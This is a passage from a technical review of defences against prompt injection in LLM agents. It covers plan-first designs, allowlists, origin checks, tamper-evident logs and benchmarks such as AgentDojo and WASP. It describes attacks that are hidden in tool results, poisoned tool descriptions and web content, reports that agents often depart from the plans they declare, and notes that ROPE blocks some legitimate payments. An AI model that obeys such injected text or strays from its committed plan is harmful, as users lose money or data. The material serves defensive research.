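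Most of these systems' results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office, Slack, travel and banking tasks while some of the data its tools return contains injected instructions. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's original evaluation included two successful injections. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document when making a payment. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

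The table shows later tests of three systems. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL and Randori on the sixteen banking tasks with GPT-5.2, repeating each task three times. Some of the CaMeL attack runs didn't finish. *SPA* reports results for all 97 tasks with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano.

| System | Utility without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
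| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| SPA, flow checks off | 53.0% | 4 of 949 |
| SPA, flow checks on | 29.0% | 0 of 949 |

Turning on the checks reduced the utility of CaMeL and SPA by nearly half and stopped only a few attacks. With checks on, the flow checker stopped about 53% of SPA's runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required more trusted data. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a similar trade-off for an adapted version of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks on it succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks run without attacks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

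Neither comparison in the table includes an ordinary step-by-step agent, so the low attack counts don't show how many attacks planning prevented. Garby and colleagues give a better indication by sorting the 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that a program written for the user's task would never include. For example, a program that summarizes recent payments has no step that sends money, so it can't carry out an injected request to send some. Committing before reading should defeat these attacks without any labels. In the other 47, the program already contains what the attacker needs, so safety depends on the data.

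Even in the group of 97, two attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its policies off. Both involved banking task 12, in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file. CaMeL wrote a program with an instruction for each tool, so it could carry out any request in the file. CaMeL made this plan in advance, but the plan left every important choice to the file's author. All four successful attacks on SPA also involved task 12. A source declaration has the same weakness if its entries are so broad that they permit anything.

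Randori avoids most of the utility loss from checking by using what Garby and colleagues call endorsement. While writing its program, before it sees any real data, the planner can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. This is similar to declaring what each source may influence. Without endorsement, utility fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. But the two successful attacks on Randori relied on an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't block this payment without also blocking the one the user intended.

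### Tool descriptions in the planner's context

A planner that never reads a document may still read descriptions of its tools, which an attacker can write. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 45 attacks delivered through MCP servers, 26 of which placed the malicious text in a tool's description. Across 18 models and 12 setups (eleven agent-building frameworks and one direct connection to the model), 22.9% of attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence, so resistance depended mainly on the model.

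The count uses a loose standard for a successful attack. In about 65% of the successful cases, the only evidence was that the agent had issued the call the attacker wanted, and the researchers confirmed the theft of a secret in 12.1%. Even so, an agent that declares its sources after loading a stranger's tool description has already read untrusted text.

ACE, which drafts its plan with generic tools, keeps these descriptions away from the planner. Li, Mallick and colleagues designed it after attacking IsolateGPT, whose planner reads them. In their test, a user asked for the fare between two streets, and two apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, could supply it. QuickRide's description included an instruction to leave MetroHail out. The planner followed it, so the user saw only QuickRide's fare.

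ACE handles a request in three stages. In the first, a model reads the request and invents the abstract apps it would need, giving each a name, a description and a format for its inputs and outputs. It then writes a program that uses them.

In the second stage, ACE looks for installed apps that can do each job. It first discards those whose descriptions differ too much from the abstract app's. A model then compares one abstract app with one installed app at a time and decides only whether they match, so QuickRide's description can't affect the decision about MetroHail. ACE also checks whether the completed plan would send private data to an app without clearance for it. In the third stage, it runs each app in isolation with only the permissions the app needs.

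ACE ran no attacker's app on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases, and used the expected app in 60.2% to 85.3% of cases, depending on the models. In 2,000 trials on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it ran an attacker's app three times, each time because the app suited the user's request and not because of the injection. Both benchmarks test control flow. They record which apps ran but don't check whether the output was correct, so an app that returned a false fare could still pass.

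On a separate test of tool use, ACE also gave correct final results in 80% to 100% of tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Matching is expensive when there are many tools, because each pair may need its own query to a model. With GPT-4o, the average cost per request rose from $0.01 with one tool to $0.55 with 26.

*SPA* found the same approach much less reliable. It offers an abstract mode modelled on ACE, and about 75% of runs in this mode failed because the system couldn't match the invented tools to the installed ones. Utility without attacks was 14.1% even with the flow checks off. The two studies used different models and benchmarks. Li, Mallick and colleagues also gave their planner a trusted note about what the agent should be able to do, based on the benchmark's description of each task. This may make matching easier, since the planner can invent tools that resemble the real ones.

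The planner can instead read real tool descriptions after someone has approved them, as in COBRA, which uses hashes to detect later changes. This gives the planner accurate information about its tools, but the reviewer has to recognise malicious text. Automatic scanning offers only limited help. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which looked for suspicious patterns in descriptions, rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Approval is manageable for a bakery with a few tools from one company. An agent that can draw on hundreds of tools from strangers has more reason to plan in abstract terms first, provided that it can then find the right tools.

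## Holding the agent to the declaration and keeping a record

An agent can write a sensible list of sources before it reads anything and then ignore the list. To hold the agent to it, the harness has to refuse any source that isn't listed, or at least keep a record that lets someone notice later that the agent departed from the list.

### What agents do when nothing enforces the plan

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents keep to their own plans. They gave three models tasks from four benchmarks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bug fixes in real software (SWE-bench Verified). Each model first wrote a plan. The harness put the plan in its context but left the model free to choose every action.

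A program then compared the plan with the log. It removed any text that didn't describe an action, matched the remaining steps to what the agent had done, and passed the run only if all the steps it could score had happened in the declared order. Extra actions between the steps didn't count against the agent.

The abstract reports that 22% to 45% of runs passed on three of the benchmarks. The detailed results include figures outside that range: 12.1% for the model Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench, and higher figures for WebArena. Longer plans did much worse. Each cell below gives the range across the three models, as a percentage of runs.

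| Benchmark | All plans | 3 steps or fewer | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 53.3–91.7 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 62.4–73.3 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench | 12.1–25.4 | 33.3–47.9 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0–3.6 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 65.9–84.5 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

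The WebArena row is the least certain, because the rates are higher and the plans shorter in the paper's text than in its table. The exact percentages in the other rows also call for some caution. Two people checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.35 with each other, and 0.31 and 0.34 with the program. It is often unclear whether an action carries out a step such as "look for the mug". A declared file is easier to check, because its name and hash either match the declaration or don't.

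The study measured steps, though, not sources. A run could pass even if the agent opened a dozen files the plan never mentioned, or fail because the agent opened the right files in the wrong order. The main lesson for source declarations is that putting a commitment in the context doesn't make a model keep it.

Oota and colleagues also tested harnesses that enforced the structure of the plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 48% of tasks when it could depart from its plan and 92% with the best enforced structure. In that structure, the agent wrote several plans and carried out each one, and a model then picked the best run, so the agent had more attempts at each task. With a structure that split the task into subgoals, the model solved 84%. The closest equivalent to a closed list of sources is a single plan that the agent can't revise. With that plan, the model solved 56% of tasks on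 ALFWorld, but its success on WebArena fell from 47% to 37%.

### Allowing only listed tools and sites

The harness can enforce a source declaration by turning its entries into allowlists of the tools, files and web domains the agent may use. It then checks each request against these lists before carrying it out, and refuses anything not listed.

Tools are the easiest to restrict. One common method has the model read the user's request and pick the tools it expects to need, after which the harness removes the others before the agent reads anything untrusted. *IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this "tool filter" on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. Across four kinds of attack, the filter reduced the average attack success rate from 13.2% to 2.1%, while the share of user tasks completed under attack fell only from 54.3% to 53.4%. It also used about a quarter fewer input tokens than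 an undefended agent, presumably because the prompt described fewer tools. Under the strongest attack, 11.1% of attempts still succeeded in the banking tasks, where the payment tool an attacker wants may well be among those the model picked.

The tool filter did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that none of four models completed more than about 15% of the tasks with the filter on. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7%. A closed list interferes little with tasks where the agent can foresee what it needs, but it prevents the agent from completing many of the others.

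Restricting domains takes more care. The harness has to check the final address of each request, since an approved page may redirect elsewhere. It has to cover every tool that can go online, because an agent with a command line can download a page without using the browser. Comparing names can also go wrong. Ma and colleagues point out that a simple text search for "evil.com" will match "notevil.com". Their program accepts a match only if no letter, digit or joining mark, such as a hyphen, comes directly before or after the name.

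### Fixing a graph of calls

A list of tools doesn't limit how often the agent calls them or what it does with them. IPIGuard, a defence by An and colleagues, makes the agent plan the individual calls. Before reading any outside data, a model draws a graph in which each node is one tool call. The model fills in the known inputs and marks the rest as unknown. An arrow from one node to another means the second call needs the first one's result. The graph has no loops, so the harness can always run a call after the calls it depends on.

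In one example, a user asks the agent to post employees' hobbies on the company website and says the employees sent them to Bob's inbox. The graph contains a call to read the inbox and a call to post a page whose text is still unknown. One employee, Eve, has written only that her hobby is on her blog. IPIGuard lets the agent add read-only calls during the task, so the agent opens the blog, which contains an injected instruction to send $1,000 to a stranger. The harness won't run the payment tool, because the graph has no payment call and the agent can't add one that isn't read-only.

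Sometimes the user's task does include a payment, and the attacker tries to change the recipient. IPIGuard uses a decoy call for this. Before the model fills in the unknown inputs, the harness prompts it to make a separate call for any instruction it has found in the context. The harness doesn't run this call but reports that it succeeded. The model then has no apparent reason to put the attacker's account number into the real payment, and can take the details from the bill.

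IPIGuard reduced the average attack success rate to 0.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 67.0% of tasks with IPIGuard and 68.0% without it. IPIGuard also made the agent take about twice as long and use more than twice as many input tokens. It limits what the agent can do when the user tells it to act on what it reads, such as paying the bills on a to-do list. An and colleagues argue that users shouldn't give such instructions, because the agent then has no good way to tell an injected task from a real one.

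When the researchers stopped letting the agent add reading calls but kept the decoy, utility without attacks fell from 69.1% to 51.6%. The attack success rate under the strongest attack also fell, but only from 0.64% to 0.32%. The version without extra reading more closely resembles an enforced source declaration, so these figures give a rough idea of how much utility might be lost by closing the list.

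An and colleagues probably understate the benefit, because they treat extra reading as safe on the grounds that it only adds to the context, and their study leaves out attacks that only change what the agent writes. A planted message that sends the agent to a false price list would not count as a successful attack, although it could ruin the result. Under a source declaration, the harness would block both the false price list and Eve's blog.

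### Comparing each call with a separate plan

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, let the agent work normally and check its calls from outside. A separate planner sees only the user's request and the tool definitions. It writes a set $S$ of permitted calls, each a pair consisting of a tool and its inputs. When the agent proposes tool $t$ with inputs $v$, the harness applies this rule:

$$
\text{decision}(t,v)=\begin{cases}
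\text{allow} & \text{if } (t,v)\in S\\
\text{block} & \text{if no call in } S \text{ uses } t\\
\text{review} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

In a review, another model judges whether the difference in inputs is harmless. For example, the planner may have written a date as `last_week` and the agent as `lastweek`.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on the InjecAgent benchmark. They made the agent unusually easy to attack by telling it to obey any command it found in a tool's output. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. Blocking every call that didn't exactly match the plan also gave 0%, but it stopped harmless behaviour in 27% of cases in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other. With reviews, the overall false alarm rate was 1.49%. The system needs one extra model call to write the plan and another for each review.

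The benchmark suits this defence because its attacks use 62 tools and its user tasks only 17, so checking tool names alone can stop many attacks. The reviewing model also receives the agent's reasoning for its call, which injected text may have shaped. Gong and Deng expect attacks through this reasoning to be difficult, partly because most tool inputs have a strict format, but they don't report testing any.

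They acknowledge that the planner can't check values it couldn't have predicted. If a user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but not its recipient. The bakery's request has the same gap unless the declaration specifies where the account number must come from.

### Checking the origin of each argument

ROPE, the system that Ma and colleagues built, checks where such values come from. It leaves the agent free to choose its steps and looks only at sensitive arguments, the inputs through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. It works as follows:

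1. Once for each set of tools, a model lists the tools that change something or send data out, marks their sensitive arguments and gives each one a default rule. People review the list.
2. For each task, a model called the router reads the user's request, the list and some facts about the user's account. It notes which sources the user named and adjusts the rules to suit the task. It never sees anything the agent reads later.
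3. While the agent works, an ordinary program records the origin of each piece of text, using information from the platform such as the verified sender of an email.
4. Before a sensitive call runs, another ordinary program checks its arguments against the rules.

The check in the last step allows a call to tool $f$ at step $t$ only if

$$x_{t,p} \in \text{Adm}_t\big(\pi(f,p)\big)\quad\text{for every sensitive argument } p$$

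where $x_{t,p}$ is the proposed value, $\pi(f,p)$ is the rule for that argument in this task, and $\text{Adm}_t$ is the set of values the rule admits, given what the agent has read so far. A rule may require the value to appear in the user's request, in a message from a sender the user named, or in the user's own protected records. Another rule fixes the value outright, and a permissive one, meant for things like the wording of an email, admits anything.

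For the bakery, this would enforce much of the column on what each source may influence, including the entry on who receives the money. Rewording the invoice wouldn't help a fraudster get a particular account number accepted, because the check doesn't interpret untrusted text. Ma and colleagues treat a file or web page as untrusted, even if the request names it, unless the system can trace all of it to an authenticated author, since anyone might have written part of it.

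On AgentDyn, ROPE kept the attack success rate between 0.2% and 0.3% across four models. Without a defence, the rate with GPT-4o-mini was 49.6%. With ROPE and no attacks, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks, about four fifths of what it completed without a defence. Far fewer tasks were completed under the other defences that kept the attack success rate low, and none under CaMeL, whose interpreter also tracks where values come from.

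These results depend on a capable router. With three cheaper models as the router, GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.0% to 23.3% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 1.6% to 5.8% of cases. Forbidding the router to loosen any default rule reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered completion further. ROPE also needs platforms that reliably report who wrote what, and assumes that no tool or tool description is malicious.

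ROPE's main drawback is that it refuses some legitimate work. In one test, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions inside. The correct account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment, just as it would have blocked a forged number. Across the runs without attacks, 96 of 411 failed after a refusal, and in 83 of those the value came only from text an attacker could have written.

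ROPE doesn't restrict free text. When a user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary, an injected instruction got it to send the colleague a phishing link as well. The check passed because the user had chosen the recipient. Read-only calls also always pass, so ROPE, like IPIGuard, can't stop an agent from opening an undeclared source. Enforcing a declaration therefore requires both an allowlist for what the agent opens and an origin check for what it does with the contents.

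### What to do after a refusal

When an agent asks for something outside its declaration, the harness can either stop the task or refuse the request and let the agent continue. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) compared these responses for rules about procedure, such as "search before answering". They gave seven models tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls and scored how much of the procedure each model followed.

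Compared with runs in which the harness didn't intervene, blocking a call with a warning improved compliance in five of the seven models. The weakest models gained the most, while two strong models did slightly worse. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst setting for four of the seven, worse even than not intervening, because the agent had no chance to recover.

The warning version let a blocked call through if the agent repeated it. Agents rarely did, but this is unsafe when the source list is a security measure, because an injected instruction could tell the agent to repeat the call. The harness should keep refusing the call and explain that the source is undeclared, so the agent can use what it has or report what is missing.

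### Keeping a log that nobody can quietly change

A refusal protects the user only during the task. To show afterwards that the agent kept to its list, the operator needs a log that is hard to alter. The log must contain the declaration and an entry for each source the agent requested, with the time, the address, a hash of the contents and whether the harness allowed the request.

One technique is to chain the entries together. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is a hash function, the harness stores

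$$r_i = (e_i,\ h_{i-1}), \qquad h_i = H(r_i)$$

so that each record contains the hash of the one before. If someone deletes the undeclared web page from the third record, $h_3$ changes and no longer matches the copy in the fourth. They could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so the harness also signs the records with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect a forgery, as long as the agent can't reach the secret one. If the harness puts the declaration in the first record, nobody can swap in a more convenient list later.

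In 2026, several people proposed formats for such logs through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. These proposals are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone may submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. The IETF lists one of them, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), as an individual draft that no IETF group has taken up. According to another proposal posted with the IETF, outsiders have no standard way to verify that an agent stayed within its declared rules.

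*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a signed receipt for each decision to allow or deny a tool call. The receipt can include a hash of the policy in force. A harness could treat the source declaration as part of that policy, so that the hash would identify which list the harness applied. For privacy, receipts leave out the tool's inputs, so if a receipt records only that the harness allowed `read_file`, a reviewer can't tell from it which file the agent opened. An optional field can hold a hash of the input, which the reviewer can compare with a fuller log kept elsewhere.

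Farley also explains what the receipts can't prove. Removing one from the middle of a chain breaks the link to the next, but removing the last few leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. A dishonest operator could therefore delete the receipt for a suspicious payment if it was the last thing the bakery's agent did. To detect this, someone outside the operator's control must hold a signed statement of how many receipts there were and the hash of the last one. A receipt marked "allow" shows only that the harness gave permission. Proving that the agent opened the file requires another record, written after the call.

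*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires each record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. An operator who writes "denied" afterwards has no evidence that anything prevented the action, so the draft requires "denied" records to be written before the action. For high-risk systems, it also requires a prior record of any action that changes something outside the agent. This requirement is the closest any of these formats comes to an advance declaration, but the record covers only the next action, and the agent may already have read hostile text by then.

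Sharif's records can also name the component that wrote them, and if they don't, readers are to assume the agent did. An agent's own log is little better than its written report. AGTP-LOG, a draft posted with the IETF (2026), rules out logs kept by the agent itself by having the platform that operates the log sign each entry with a key the agent doesn't control.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes signing a record of the whole session, including the inputs and results of tool calls. This would let a reviewer see exactly what the agent read. But the record would also contain any private data the agent read, so the operator would have to control who can see it and decide how long to keep it. The draft expired in August 2026.

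### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Birkholz and colleagues, companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months and hand them over when an authority makes a reasoned request. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to an agent that pays a bakery's invoices.

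The duties have also been delayed. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the start date, but the European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that these mainly bought time. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, systems for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk now have until 2 December 2027, and other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

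None of these logging duties appears to require a list of sources in advance. Birkholz and colleagues examined eleven sets of rules and standards, including the AI Act, the payment card industry's security standard and the controls for US government cloud services. They found eleven kinds of requirement shared by all or most of the frameworks, such as automatic logging, timestamps and protection against tampering, but not an advance list of sources. Because they looked for shared requirements, they could have missed a duty that appears in only one framework.

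The closest rule they cite is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a watchlist. The AI Act requires the log to name the reference database the system checked. The system records this source during use, but nobody has to commit to it beforehand. A company would therefore adopt source declarations by choice, although the resulting log might help it meet existing duties.

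### Measuring how well the list matches the log

With a declaration and a reliable log, a reviewer can calculate two simple measures. Let $D$ be the set of sources the agent declared and $O$ the set it opened. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|D \cap O|}{|O|}, \qquad \text{use} = \frac{|D \cap O|}{|D|}$$

where the bars mean "the number of sources in". Coverage is the share of opened sources that the agent had declared. Use is the share of declared sources that it opened.

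Suppose a charity asks an agent to draft its annual report. The agent declares 12 sources and opens 9, of which 7 were on the list. Coverage is 7/9, or 78%, and use is 7/12, or 58%. The reviewer should look at the two undeclared sources and the five it declared but never opened. If the audited accounts were among those five, the figures in the report must have come from somewhere else.

An agent can inflate its coverage by declaring sources it doesn't need. If it declares 500 sources and opens 9 of them, its coverage is 100%, because everything it opened was on the list. Its use is 9/500, or 1.8%, which shows the padding. The reviewer learned nothing about the task from the other 491 entries, and if injected text had directed the agent to any of them, the harness would have allowed it.

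An agent can pad its declaration without bad intent. IPIGuard tells its planner that it won't be able to add tools later and should therefore "invoke every available tool that might provide relevant information". Any agent that can't add to its list later has the same reason to include too much. Rewarding agents for high coverage would make the problem worse.

The results also depend on how the reviewer counts entries. If the agent declares one folder containing 500 files and opens 9 of them, counting the folder as a single source gives 100% on both measures. Counting the files it contained at the time of the declaration gives 1.8% again. The number of pages on a web domain may be unknown, so the reviewer should report broad entries separately rather than count each as one source.

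When the harness blocks every undeclared source, everything the agent opens is on the list, so coverage is always 100%. The reviewer should then calculate coverage from the sources the agent requested, including those the harness refused. In the charity example, if the harness had blocked the two undeclared sources, coverage of requests would still be 78%, and the two refusals might point to a poor list or an attempted attack. The harness can check each request as it arrives, but it can calculate use only after the task ends.

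Low use is sometimes reasonable. An agent may list a backup in case a website is down, or a contract it needs only if an invoice looks wrong. A strict minimum could encourage it to open every file on the list briefly, which would raise use to 100% without improving the work. The rate of use is more informative across many similar tasks. If an agent prepares the same report every month and never opens 40 of the sources it declares, the reviewer can take them off the list, starting with those that strangers can edit.

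## Whether commitments made in advance stop injected instructions

Researchers test defences against injected instructions by planting some and counting how often agents follow them. In the tests closest to a source declaration, agents committed in advance to a set of tools or to a complete program.

### How the tests work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four sets of apps filled with invented data. Each test case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one, the user asks how many appointments she has today, while the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code from her inbox. Each user task comes with a sequence of tool calls that solves it. The benchmark plants the attacker's text in something those calls return, so the agent is likely to read it.

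When the run ends, one program checks whether the agent did the user's task, which gives utility, and another checks whether the attacker got what they wanted, which gives the attack success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which ran 13 models through the benchmark, scored attacks the same way, from the final state of the apps and the record of tool calls.

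Within each app, the benchmark combines every user task with every attacker goal:

$$40\cdot 6 + 21\cdot 5 + 20\cdot 7 + 16\cdot 9 = 629$$

The terms stand for the office, Slack, travel and banking apps. The total of 629 cases covers only 27 attacker goals, so a defence that happens to block a few of them can look very good.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is not very capable. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of user tasks without attacks and carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases. Command R+, a weaker model, completed 25.4% of user tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in only 1.0% of cases. One travel attack never worked on GPT-4o because it required two unrelated tasks, booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal details, and the model often completed only one.

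*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) moved the test to working copies of two websites, the code-hosting site GitLab and the Reddit-style forum Postmill. The attacker can do only what an ordinary visitor can, such as open an issue or post a comment. The user's tasks are short, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. The attacker's 21 goals include deleting the user's project and changing the email address on her account. Pairing each goal with two user tasks and two forms of injection gives 84 cases.

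WASP has two attack scores. The intermediate score counts runs in which the injection diverted the agent from the user's task, and the end-to-end score counts runs in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Agents of early 2025 began to follow the injection in 16% to 86% of cases but finished the attacker's task in only 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues conclude that the agents weren't capable enough to finish. If so, the end-to-end rate could rise as agents improve, even if they become no easier to divert.

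### Choosing the tools before reading anything

In AgentDojo's original experiments with GPT-4o, the tool filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. Without a defence, the rate was 47.7% in one of the paper's comparisons and 57.7% in another.

The filter works well here because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker usually needs to send or change something. An agent that has kept only the tool for reading email can't forward a security code, however persuasive the injected text is. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack.

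Debenedetti and colleagues describe another gap, which AgentDojo doesn't test. If the user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an instruction planted during the first can remain in the context until a later task gives the agent the tool needed to carry it out. A fresh tool list for each task doesn't prevent this unless the harness also clears the context. Source declarations have the same problem, since a page the agent was allowed to read for one task can still influence it during the next.

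The filter didn't limit which emails or pages the agent opened, so the attacker's text still entered the context. AgentDojo would be a hard test for a list of sources because it hides injections in data the agent has reason to read. It therefore doesn't measure whether a list blocks planted pages that the task never required. A declaration that listed the whole inbox would let the planted email in, but one that listed a single message might keep it out.

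In other respects, AgentDojo is an easy test of early commitment. Agents using the tool filter completed few of the tasks in AgentDyn. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn's tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, and an agent can't complete such tasks by ignoring everything it reads.

### Baya's program

The most detailed test of advance commitment on websites is the 2026 study of Baya, the web agent that Chow and colleagues built. Baya works in four stages:

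1. Before any user arrives, the researchers write an interface for the website. It lists the operations available, with the inputs each one needs, what it changes and which errors it can return.
2. A coding agent receives the user's request and the interface but has no access to the website or the rest of the internet. It writes a Python program and tests it on made-up responses.
3. A separate process runs the program on the live website.
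4. If the program fails, the coding agent receives the old program and a restricted error message, and may rewrite it up to three times.

Suppose a user wants to add the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to her basket. The program fetches the products, removes the expensive ones, sorts the rest by rating and adds the first. If a product description contains an injected command, the program handles it as text and no language model reads it. Of 627 programs the researchers analysed, only 11 called a model while running, for tasks such as interpreting reviews. That model had no tools and could only return a value to the program.

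Injected text therefore has almost no way to reach a model that can choose actions. The main exception is the error message in the fourth stage, which resembles the weak point Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's retries. Chow and colleagues require the interface to keep all website content out of its error messages, and treat an interface that breaks this rule as outside their threat model.

On the 84 WASP cases, no injection led Baya to take even a first step towards the attacker's goal with any of the three models tested. The design nearly guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the design. It was much harder to predict how many ordinary tasks an agent could complete without seeing the site first.

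### How much work Baya completed

The researchers compared Baya with two step-by-step agents on 581 WebArena tasks, which cover GitLab, a forum, a shop and the shop's administration pages. One agent used only a browser, and the other also had the interface and site guidance that Baya received. On average across three models, Baya completed 77.8% of tasks, the agent with the interface and guidance completed 66.7%, and the browser-only agent completed 55.1%.

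Most of Baya's lead over the agent with both came from the forum, where Baya completed between 83% and 87% of tasks and the other agent between 38% and 44%. Across the remaining three sites, the per-site results work out to about 76% for Baya and 72% for the agent with both. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did clearly better with Baya on those sites; with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent with both completed slightly more tasks. A fairer summary than the overall averages is that fixing the program in advance did little harm on these tasks and sometimes helped.

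The losses came from the extra steps Baya's program has to complete. To repeat an old order in a browser, an agent opens the order history and clicks "Reorder". Baya's program has to find the customer and the order, create a basket, add the item, supply the addresses and submit the purchase, and it can fail at any of these steps.

WebArena's tasks also suit a fixed program. An earlier analysis by Piet and colleagues found that ordinary code could handle 81% of them and the other 19% needed a model only to interpret text. None required the agent to take new instructions from what it read. The 77.8% figure therefore does not measure how well Baya would handle a request such as "find the email from my boss and do what it says", which Baya's design excludes.

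### What the attack rates count

In their summary, Chow and colleagues report attack success rates of 16.2% for the agent with both browser and interface and 25.5% for the browser-only agent. These rates are averages of the intermediate scores, so they count agents that began to follow an injection even if the attacker gained nothing. The table shows the individual scores and the share of user tasks completed in the same tests, all as percentages. Baya's intermediate score was zero in every row.

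| Model and site | Diverted: browser only | Diverted: browser and interface | Task done: Baya | Task done: browser only | Task done: browser and interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GitLab | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, forum | 25.0 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GitLab | 4.2 | 6.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, forum | 27.8 | 52.8 | 77.8 | 50.0 | 27.8 |
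| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GitLab | 46.0 | 2.1 | 50.0 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, forum | 50.0 | 36.1 | 61.1 | 36.0 | 50.0 |

DeepSeek with both browser and interface had an end-to-end rate of 5.6% on the forum, or two of 36 cases. Every other end-to-end score was zero, including all of those for the browser-only agent. The browser-only agent was therefore as safe as Baya in terms of completed attacks, but injections took temporary control of Baya far less often. The intermediate score, which counts these temporary takeovers, is the better guide to what might happen with a more capable agent or an easier attack, but the 25.5% is not the share of users who would have lost something.

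Baya sometimes completed fewer tasks than the other agents in these tests. With Claude on the forum, the agent with both matched Baya's perfect security record and completed 91.7% of the users' tasks, compared with 61.1% for Baya. With DeepSeek on GitLab, Baya completed half of the tasks, while both step-by-step agents completed more than three quarters.

### Whether limited access or the fixed plan does the work

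Unlike an ordinary web agent, Baya can reach the site only through listed operations, and it settles the order of those operations in advance. A source declaration would normally limit an agent's access but not fix the order of its operations.

Results from the agent that had both the interface and a browser help to separate the two. Adding the interface reduced the intermediate score from 46.0% to 2.1% with DeepSeek on GitLab, and from 25.0% to zero with Claude on the forum. Chow and colleagues attribute such improvements to the interface's narrower view. A request for an issue's title can return just the title, whereas the browser shows the whole page, including strangers' comments. But with Gemini on the forum, the score rose from 27.8% to 52.8%. When they had both tools, Gemini and DeepSeek relied more on the browser, while Claude made more use of the interface.

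The researchers infer that access to an interface doesn't prevent injection but that planning before reading does. Their results support the first point, but the second is less certain because the comparison agent could always go back to the browser. This is like giving an agent a list of approved sources without blocking any others. To isolate the effect of the plan, the researchers would need to test a step-by-step agent restricted to the interface. That agent would still read strangers' comments whenever a task required it, so some injections would probably divert it, but the study can't show how many.

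A comparison with another defence, Untrusted Content Masking, doesn't settle the matter either. That system lets an agent choose its steps one at a time but hides the parts of a page that strangers can write. A second model reads those parts when necessary and can return only restricted answers. On GitLab with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both this system and Baya had attack scores of zero. Both agents also scored zero without any defence, so these cases were too easy to show which system stops attacks better. Baya completed more of the 154 ordinary GitLab tasks, 92.9% against 75.3%.

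### What the commitment costs

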